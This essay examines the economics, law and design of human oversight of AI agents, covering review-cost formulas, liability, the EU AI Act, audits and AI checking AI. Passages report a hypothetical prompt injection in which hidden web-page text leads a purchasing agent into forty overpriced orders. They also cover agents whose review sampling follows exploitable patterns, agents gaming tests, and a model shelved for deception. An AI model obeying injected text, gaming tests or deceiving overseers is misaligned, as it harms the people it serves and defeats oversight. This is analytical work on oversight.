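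Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's work to change. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their forecast as one in which people and organisations stay mostly in control, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs. In the refund shop, clerks would set limits, examine samples of payments and investigate odd patterns. Most of that work is on the loop or out of it, so the forecast could hold even if clerks no longer approved each refund. It doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually described.

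The two have since answered their critics. According to daily.dev's *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of their reply, they maintain that meaningful integration takes time even though anyone can open an AI tool instantly. They see little middle ground between their view and that of "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress, because the two views differ on what causes technology to change society.

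Narayanan may use the word "oversight" loosely. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. An executive who signs whatever the AI proposes is formally in the loop, but this resembles the loss of oversight that Hendrycks fears.

Slow adoption alone is as consistent with steady pressure toward full autonomy as it is with a lasting mix of human and AI work. The forecast about oversight work is more relevant, but it depends on supervisors still adding something firms will pay for.

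### Why the last human step gains value

One reason they might comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Kremer's theory concerns work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product. In its simplest form:

expected value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A product's expected value is the value of a perfect one multiplied by the chance that every step goes right. Suppose a law firm earns $1,000 for a sound contract, which takes five steps, and each step goes right 90% of the time. The expected value is $590. If AI raises four of the steps to 99%, the expected value rises to $865. The lawyer still does the fifth step, finding out what the client wants. Raising her success rate on that step from 90% to 95% would have added $33 a contract before the AI arrived, and now adds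 $48.

She also has more time for that step. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, call this the focus mechanism, and they find that workers' income can rise under partial automation as a result. Suppose the extra attention raises her success rate to 98%. The firm should keep her on the step as long as:

V × Q × (q_lawyer − q_AI) > cost of lawyer − cost of AI

Q is the product of the other four steps' success rates. If the lawyer costs $50 more per contract than the AI, and the AI could do her step correctly 92% of the time, replacing her would lose $58 of value per contract, so the firm keeps her. If the other steps each still succeeded only 90% of the time, the loss would be $39 and the firm would replace her, so automating those steps has protected her job.

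This protection ends as the AI improves. At 94%, replacing her lowers the contract's value by $38 but saves $50. At 99%, the AI does the last step better than she does, so replacing her raises the contract's value as well as cutting its cost.

Even while the lawyer's step is safe from automation, the firm may need fewer lawyers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends partly on demand. Cheaper and better legal work may attract enough new clients to keep all the lawyers busy, or the firm may do the same amount of work with fewer lawyers.

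The order of steps can also lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who has AI run an analysis and then draft a report. Handing a step in the middle to a person interrupts the chain and adds another point where somebody must check or redo work. In data on actual AI use, Demirer and colleagues find that similar steps are more likely to go to AI when neighbouring steps do. This fits their explanation, though neighbouring steps may also share features that make them easy to automate.

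### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of each task, Yᵢ, as follows:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Ten tasks that each produce 100 units then give a total of 10, and doubling the output of one task raises that total by about 5%. If machines make nine of the tasks infinitely productive, the total rises only to 100, and doubling the output of the last task doubles the total. Sytsma's Agent World has no such limit, because its agents can do any job.

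Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output.

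Weak links delay the gains from automation, but they don't guarantee that people will still be needed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine does more per dollar than a person. They estimate that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that does half as much per dollar as a person today would catch up in about 23 years, if the ratio of wages to machine prices stayed the same. Their preliminary estimate is that American businesses' productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no more tasks after 1950.

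The value of the remaining human steps also gives firms a reason to automate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as data accumulates. When tasks depend on one another in this model, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with little data. Automation then rises until it covers every task, provided that machines keep improving without limit at each one as data grows. The lawyer's conversations with her clients may be hard to learn from while they are private, but a firm can start collecting that data by recording them.

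## The case that law, liability and design set the level of autonomy

Even if the law firm can afford to record its lawyers' conversations, its clients have a right to confidentiality, and the lawyers may not want to train their own replacement. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue for laws that would give workers more control over how firms use their expertise as training data. Under such a law, a person might keep doing the last step of the contract for much longer, even with the same technology.

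On a third view, developers, courts and legislators choose how much a machine does on its own, within the limits of what it can do. Costs and competition still matter, but many of a firm's costs, and many of the ways its rivals are allowed to undercut it, depend on rules that people can change.

### The same agent at any level

Feng and colleagues showed how one research agent could run at any of five levels of autonomy with the same model and tools. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through thousands of sums unsupervised. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account has much more agency, but little autonomy if it needs approval before every step. A cautious firm can limit either one. The refund shop could require a clerk's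 approval, or let the software act alone but make it unable to pay out more than $50.

This shows that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, but not that a firm choosing a low level will stay in business. A low level may not make an agent much safer, either. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" about as risky as one that can earn money by itself.

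Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should rule out the highest level of autonomy. All four work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. By that definition, refund software with a fixed set of functions is never fully autonomous, even if nobody supervises it.

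Mitchell and colleagues considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values. They concluded that it increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. For example, an agent that writes new code can create a security hole that its developers didn't foresee. For efficiency they found both benefits and risks, because an agent can save time but can also make a chain of errors that people have to fix. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and preferred agents that leave people some control.

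One example given in support of human control is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People found the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human control of nuclear weapons, where one error could kill millions, but a weaker one for human control of refunds, which a shop can correct later.

In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues also wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because such an agent could drain its owner's bank account. This voluntary restraint didn't last, and by that autumn Google had published its Agent Payments Protocol, which supports purchases that the user never sees.

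### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

The neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more radical design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to help a patient, then decide what to prescribe.

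This resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but Bengio and colleagues think that keeping an AI from acting isn't enough to make it safe. Current training methods teach AI systems to imitate people and to earn rewards, and either could give a system aims such as preserving itself. Even an AI that only gives advice could then slant that advice to serve its aims.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a kind of training that might avoid this. Software would first relabel the training text, so that "this drug is safe" became "the manufacturer claimed in March that this drug is safe". The system would then treat the claim as evidence to explain rather than something to repeat. Training would reward predictions only for fitting a fixed set of data, regardless of what happened after people acted on them, so the system would gain nothing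 by steering events.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A central assumption is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which would be rare unless something in training encouraged them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The relabelling software so far exists only as a list of requirements.

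Many customers want an AI that acts, and a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for it. Suppose the shop's refund agent proposes to pay $180 to a new account. The Scientist AI estimates a 30% chance of fraud, and ordinary software blocks the payment because the shop's limit is 5%. This makes the agent safer, but it also makes the clerk easier to replace, because a machine now does the checking. The Scientist AI's inventors intended it as an alternative to agents, but used this way it could help firms remove human oversight.

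Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They rely on technical guardrails, security measures and the law to prevent this. The design therefore gives people a safer option but can't ensure that they use it as intended. Much of the funding for it is public. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

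### Steering AI toward helping workers

Some economists think firms automate too much because their incentives are distorted. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) blames technologists, managers and policymakers. Technologists like to copy human abilities because they already know those abilities are possible and useful. Managers find it simpler to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business around what people and machines could do together. Policymakers tax wages more heavily than investment in machines. The "trap" is an equilibrium in which people whose labour is no longer needed lack the bargaining power to improve their position.

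To illustrate the tax problem, Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first pays payroll taxes and has workers who pay income tax.

Taxes can decide close cases. Suppose a clerk's check costs a company $1.00, including 15 cents of employment tax, and software can do it equally well for 90 cents. The company buys the software, although without the tax the clerk would cost only 85 cents. But Alder's decision to drop its clerks wasn't close. Even if the clerks had been 15 cents a claim cheaper, Alder would still have gained 65 cents a claim by dropping them.

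Acemoglu and colleagues describe another distortion. Workers who are hard to replace can often demand more than they would earn elsewhere, and automation lets shareholders take the difference. Suppose a technician earns $100,000 but could earn only $70,000 in another job, and a machine could do her work for $90,000. The firm saves $10,000 by replacing her. If her pay elsewhere reflects what she would produce there, society spends $90,000 to free up $70,000 worth of work.

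They also argue that AI is better suited to helping experts than to replacing them, because software that works alone has to be nearly flawless, while a stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible. This argument gets weaker as AI gets more reliable. When they made it in February 2026, they thought AI that could replace all human expertise was a distant goal. Progress since then has made that view harder to maintain. Their points about tax and bargaining power don't depend on that forecast.

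Their nine policy proposals include taxing labour and software equally and using public spending to favour tools that help workers. American public insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, so the government has great influence over what hospitals buy. It used that influence in a 2009 law that introduced payments and penalties to encourage electronic health records. The share of hospitals that had them then rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade.

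It is less clear whether officials could pick the right tools. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, notes that an AI teaching aid might make skilled teachers more valuable or might let less skilled people compete with them. He also finds no clear link between most of the nine proposals and a specific market failure. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) likewise calls the distinction between automating work and augmenting it vague and undertested. These objections are stronger against subsidies for chosen tools than against equal taxes, which don't require anyone to predict a tool's effects.

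Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that coaches cleaners with Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ because their designers wanted different things. But they say they can't predict which approach will prevail.

### What law and insurance add to the costs

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most direct legal requirement for human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who is creditworthy. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and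 to August 2028 for AI that is part of products with their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It may be enough for a recruiter to watch the software rank applicants and be able to intervene, so a firm could move her from approving each decision to supervising the software without breaking the law. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

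Firms that the Act does cover also risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. If dropping human oversight saved it €3 million a year, the saving would outweigh the risk only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were below 5%.

A firm can also comply with an oversight rule on paper by appointing a supervisor who has little chance of catching the AI's mistakes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests, and told them that university rules required a human check. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Effective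 oversight would have required more time or a better way to choose which answers to check, and the employer would have had to pay for either.

Liability law makes firms pay for the harm they cause and leaves them to decide how to prevent it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. If the technology is so complex that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one. The directive also covers damage to personal property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer whose refund went to the wrong account.

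Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective AI system owes a victim full compensation even if a third party was also at fault, such as an employee at another company who approved the AI's harmful action. Human approval therefore helps the manufacturer mainly if it prevents harm.

Firms usually insure themselves against claims like these, but some insurers have started to exclude AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some other policies, which applies to almost any claim that arises from the use of AI. Because an exclusion that broad applies whether or not a person approved the AI's action, it discourages firms from using AI but gives those that still use it no reason to supervise it.

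An insurer that charged less for supervised AI would give companies a reason to supervise it. Suppose it charged 30 cents a claim to cover an AI refund agent that worked alone, but 5 cents if clerks made enough spot checks. The 25-cent saving wouldn't pay for a $1.00 check on every claim, but it would pay for a check on one claim in four.

### Keeping a person to take the blame

Companies have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

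Blaming a human operator for a failure can protect the reputation of an automated system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares some operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and reduced the flow of cooling water. Early accounts put much of the blame on them.

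A firm may therefore pay for a human approver who prevents no mistakes. Suppose a refund company's clerk stops reading claims and approves each one in three seconds, which costs less than 2 cents in wages. Mistakes cost an average of 40 cents a claim, as they did at Alder without approval. If the company can avoid half of these losses by pointing out that a person approved the payments, the clerk saves it 20 cents a claim before wages. The company then has a reason to keep her, and it can also advertise that a human approves every refund.

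If the company has to pay for every mistake, no matter who approved it, a clerk who spends three seconds on each approval is a waste of money. A careful check would still cost more than it saved, so the company lets the software act alone. If mistakes were much more expensive, it would pay for the careful check. Stricter liability can therefore lead to either full autonomy or real supervision, depending on how much mistakes cost.

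Developers may present their software as advisory to avoid regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 American law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This encourages developers to build assistants, but it can't ensure that busy doctors carry out that review.

Courts can sometimes treat a decision as automated even when a human formally makes it. EU data protection law restricts important decisions about people that machines make alone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

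### Restraint and its price

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which are especially serious in an agent that works alone. The restraint applied only to that model, and by November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

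Governments have so far called for human control of AI more than they have required it. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight and independent checks. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

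That order makes sense because, if Britain alone made refund companies employ clerks, Alder could move abroad and serve the same shops for less than half the cost. A firm that holds back alone has the same problem, as Birch discovered. This is the main objection to the idea that law and design can set the level of autonomy, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues largely accept it. They think competition between companies and between countries favours more agentic AI, and that global coordination is the only solution.

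Even without global coordination, a large market can set conditions for everyone who sells there. The EU's AI Act applies to both European and foreign developers that supply the European market. If every company that handled refunds for European shops had to employ clerks, Alder couldn't undercut Birch by dropping its clerks. But European shops would pay more for refund handling than their foreign competitors, so some of the competitive pressure would shift from the refund companies to the shops. The extra cost might be trivial for a shop but ruinous for a software company that had to approve every step its agents took.

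Licensing could enforce limits on autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate in a particular setting. An outside body would review the developer's evidence that the agent stays within that level and run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting. But certificates would do little to restrain competition unless the law or major customers required them.

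Licences for people can also preserve human roles, by reserving certain decisions for doctors or lawyers. Their drawback is that they protect the incomes of those who already hold them. Acemoglu and colleagues would loosen some of these licences so that, for example, nurse practitioners with AI tools could do more of doctors' work.

An international agreement would leave fewer places for an unrestrained competitor to go. But each country could gain by breaking it while the others complied, and Sytsma's estimates suggest that the gain could be large. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope that safer AI would make agreement easier, since countries could give up dangerous agents and keep many of the benefits. How much they could keep depends on what a system that only predicts can achieve. If Gwern is right that agents are more useful and more intelligent than such systems, countries would give up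 a great deal.

### Where the three views part

People disagree about whether human checks on AI's work will remain worth their cost. Those who expect steady pressure toward autonomy think better software will make too few mistakes to justify the checks, while those who expect a lasting mix of assistance and autonomy think it will often be cheaper for people to catch the last mistakes than for engineers to eliminate them. If law sets the level of autonomy, the answer depends heavily on who has to pay for the mistakes.

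They also disagree about whether human checkers improve results. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, the people eventually caused more errors than they prevented. If the same happens in offices and hospitals, firms will have no commercial reason to keep human checkers, and laws that require them will preserve jobs without making AI safer. If people do catch important mistakes, the case for both a lasting mix of human and AI work and the legal requirements is much stronger.

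Industries that automated earlier offer a test of all three views. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, as the law requires. The result depends on whether human roles have also lasted where firms were free to remove them, and whether firms got the rules relaxed once the machines were good enough.

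## When checking an AI's work costs more than its mistakes

Where no rule requires a human check, a firm has a commercial reason to keep one only while the check saves more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the AI gets an action wrong, L the firm's loss from each mistake, d the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Review pays while:

d × p × L > c

Suppose a shop pays $2 for a clerk to check a refund, the clerk catches 70% of mistakes, and each mistake costs the shop $400. If the AI gets 2% of refunds wrong, a check saves $5.60 on average. If it gets 0.5% wrong, a check saves only $1.40 and the shop does better without it. The break-even error rate is about 0.7%, but it rises if reviewers are tired or if somebody else bears part of the loss:

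| Reviewers | Mistakes caught | Shop's loss per mistake | Review stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70% | $400 | 0.7% |
| Tired | 35% | $400 | 1.4% |
| Alert, shop bears a quarter of the loss | 70% | $100 | 2.9% |
| Tired, shop bears a quarter of the loss | 35% | $100 | 5.7% |

In the last case, the shop would leave an AI unchecked even if it got one refund in 20 wrong. Some of the checks the shop drops would have prevented more in losses than they cost. At an error rate of 3%, for example, a tired clerk's check costs $2 and prevents $4.20 of losses, but saves the shop only $1.05 of that.

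Review can be worth its cost even when errors are rare. If an AI makes a one-in-a-million error that costs $10 million, the average loss is $10 an action, and a $2 review that catches 70% of such errors saves $7. This assumes that the firm can cover the loss. A company with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the same review saves it only $1.40. The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay alert for an error they may never see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking very accurate work can become more expensive. If reviewers caught only 10% of these errors, the review would save $1, and even a firm that could cover the full loss would drop it.

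The rule also applies to one action at a time, and firms that automate may take many more actions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half.

### How much to check, and when to stop

Reviewers can also check more or less thoroughly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. In his main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. An error takes ten minutes to fix if she finds it and ten hours to deal with if she doesn't. Checking then stops paying at an error rate of about 0.85%, and above that rate the best time to spend is:

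minutes of checking = 5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

If the AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong, she should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. At 1% she should spend less than a minute, and below 0.85% she should stop checking. While she is still checking, a better AI saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because she always stops when 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. The exact pattern depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search for errors, but it shows how human work could gradually shrink to nothing without anyone deciding to end it.

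A firm needs to know its AI's error rate before it can safely stop checking the work. Lijo calculates that 352 consecutive error-free drafts in an audit would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.85%. By the same method, the shop would need about 420 error-free refunds to show that its AI's rate was below 0.7%, and it could collect those in a day. For the $10 million error, review stops being worth its cost only when the rate falls to about one in 3.5 million, and a firm would need more than ten million error-free audits to show that its AI had reached that rate. Firms will therefore find it easy to justify dropping checks on small, frequent decisions, but their own records will hardly ever be enough to justify it when mistakes would be rare but disastrous.

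### Errors that spread

An AI agent can also repeat a mistake before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees an order. A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

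They put this into a formula for the average cost of an action:

T(a) = c_r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r is the cost of a review, h is the average harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the harm from not reviewing, which rises faster as more actions go unreviewed. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is:

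a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

If h is above c_r, the firm should review everything. When h is below c_r, Darapaneni and colleagues write that "some autonomy pays, but full autonomy does not". Their own formula contradicts this. The value of a* reaches 1, meaning no review at all, once h falls to c_r/(1 + 2β). With their β of 1.5, that is a quarter of the cost of a review. For a $2 review, the results are:

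| Average harm from an unreviewed action | Cheapest share to leave unreviewed |
|---|---|
| $2.00 or more | None |
| $1.60 | 8% |
| $0.80 | 50% |
| $0.60 | 78% |
| $0.50 or less | All |

If the harm is 40 cents, for example, an action costs $1.00 on average with no review, $1.05 if people review a tenth of actions, and $2.00 if they review everything.

Without spreading, the firm would switch from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing as soon as the harm fell below $2. Spreading makes it cheapest to review only some actions while the harm is between $2 and 50 cents. This supports the view that partial automation can last, but only while the harm stays in that range, and it will eventually fall below 50 cents if the AI keeps improving.

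The firm can also leave it by limiting the spread. For example, if making the purchasing agent stop automatically after three unusual orders cuts β to 0.25, full autonomy becomes cheapest at a harm of $1.33 instead of 50 cents.

Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these quantities in a real deployment. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, so it overstates the benefit of review.

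### When the worker decides how much to check

So far the firm has chosen how much to check. In many offices the choice belongs to the person using the AI, who bears the effort of checking but only some of the cost of a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and check nothing. If she delegates the task, the chance of success is:

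p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The AI does the task correctly with probability p_a. If it makes a mistake, the person checking its work notices with probability φ and then does the task correctly herself with probability p_w.

In this model, the worker's benefit from delegating rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in skill can switch her from one to the other. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. By their figures, a fairly fast worker switches when she can catch about 35% of the AI's errors. If she is slightly worse at checking than that, she does everything by hand, but if she is slightly better, she gives every task to the AI and her success rate falls from 75% to about 74%.

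She accepts this because she saves about an eighth of her effort. Both she and her employer judge the AI correctly, but her employer loses almost twice as much as she does from each failure and gains less from her saved effort, so it would prefer her to keep working by hand.

A more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose an equally fast worker can't spot any of the AI's errors. When the AI gets 65% of tasks right, she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for her, and her success rate drops to 70%.

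Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases without AI and 15 with it, and took about a third less time with AI. The example shows how to apply the model to data, but a difference of two cases for one person is barely evidence that the model is right.

An employer could pay for accuracy, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose a check takes effort that a worker values at $1 and catches 70% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus for each correct result has to be more than $14 to make checking worth her while. If the AI is wrong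 0.1% of the time, the bonus has to be more than $1,400, because she will nearly always collect it without checking. Employers can avoid this if they can observe the checking itself and pay for it. In Huang and colleagues' model, such payments lead more workers to check what they delegate.

### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one firm to the whole economy. They argue that AI makes work cheaper to produce much faster than people can make it cheaper to verify. In their model:

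- cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)
- cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until mistakes show / reviewer's experience

The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the work depends on people, and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was right. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Firms automate a task once that costs less than a human wage, but they can afford to verify the work only if that costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

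They describe the arrangement in which people approve AI's work as "dynamically unstable", because it destroys the expertise it depends on. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work. In their model, if AI takes on half of that work and firms don't replace it with other practice, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of verification doubles. If the cost of checking a report rises from $50 to $100, a firm willing to pay up to $80 will no longer pay for the check. When senior staff correct the AI, they also produce training data that helps it replace them. Each firm gains by automating junior work today, but the resulting shortage of reviewers comes later and affects everyone.

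Firms then deploy AI they can't verify because doing so is what Catalini and colleagues call "privately rational", as it is for the shop that bears a quarter of its losses. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking also benefits others, for example by producing better tools and knowledge about how AI fails, so firms would check too little even if they paid for all their own mistakes.

The argument about lost expertise is weaker than the argument about who bears the loss. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their account, but it doesn't show that firms will run short of experienced reviewers, who could also learn from simulated cases. Their formulas also give opposite results depending on how wages are set. If wages are fixed, a loss of experience makes verification more expensive. But in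 an extension where pay rises more than proportionally with experience, less experienced reviewers cost less per check.

More verification may not always help, either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from useful work to aims their owners don't share, such as passing a test without solving the problem. If every firm spends more on verification, agents do more useful work and firms want more employees to go with it. Wages then rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so agents that partly value profit have less reason to do it, which undoes some of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms could do better by jointly moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification, but no firm would have the same reason to do this alone.

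### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Firms can change how long it takes to check AI's output, although MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of Catalini's work, describes the time people need as "fixed by biology". If better evidence on the clerk's screen cut the cost of a check from $2 to 50 cents, review would be worth its cost until the AI's error rate fell below 0.18%, instead of 0.7%. In the long run, she will keep her job only if the cost of a check falls as fast as the AI's error rate or the mistakes become more expensive.

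Firms can also check less of the work. If the shop's clerk looks at one refund in 20, review costs an average of 10 cents a refund instead of $2. She will miss most individual mistakes, but she can still discover that something is wrong with the system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes sampling to find out whether researchers still understand the work that AI does for them. If they fail to understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same confidence takes 459 audits if the failure rate is 1%, and about 4.6 million if it is one in a million. Sampling can therefore catch common faults at low cost, but it is impractical for catching rare disasters.

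Reviewers can do better than checking a random sample if the AI indicates which answers are doubtful. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops rules that use the AI's confidence scores to choose which decisions to review, so that people review as few as possible while the overall error rate stays below a target. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much review such information saves in a regulated firm. When the tool gave only answers, people had to review everything. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could review 49% and stay within the permitted error rate in 17 of 20 configurations. When the tool checked itself as well, the share fell to 44%, but that was the only version to exceed the error limit. Halving the work is a large saving, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of producing the answers.

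Ordinary software should use a random number generator to pick the samples for human review. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told AI agents to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. When the requests had no identifying numbers, the agents sent none of the 384 to review. In a test with specially designed numbers, every request they picked fitted a simple rule, such as having a number divisible by 100. A fraudster who worked out the rule could avoid review.

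Catalini and colleagues accept that as AI does more work, people will inevitably check only a sample of it. Sampling weakens their claim that people can't afford to oversee AI, but not their claim that human approval is unstable. If a clerk checks a sample of refunds after the money has gone out, the AI is already issuing refunds without the clerk's approval.

### Letting AI check AI

An AI reviewer that cost 2 cents a refund and caught half of the mistakes would be worth using until the error rate fell below 0.01%, while the clerk stops being worth paying below 0.7%. It would also bring that point closer by leaving fewer mistakes for her to catch. If the shop's AI gets 2% of refunds wrong and an AI reviewer catches 70% of those mistakes, only 0.6% of refunds are still wrong, which is below the clerk's break-even rate.

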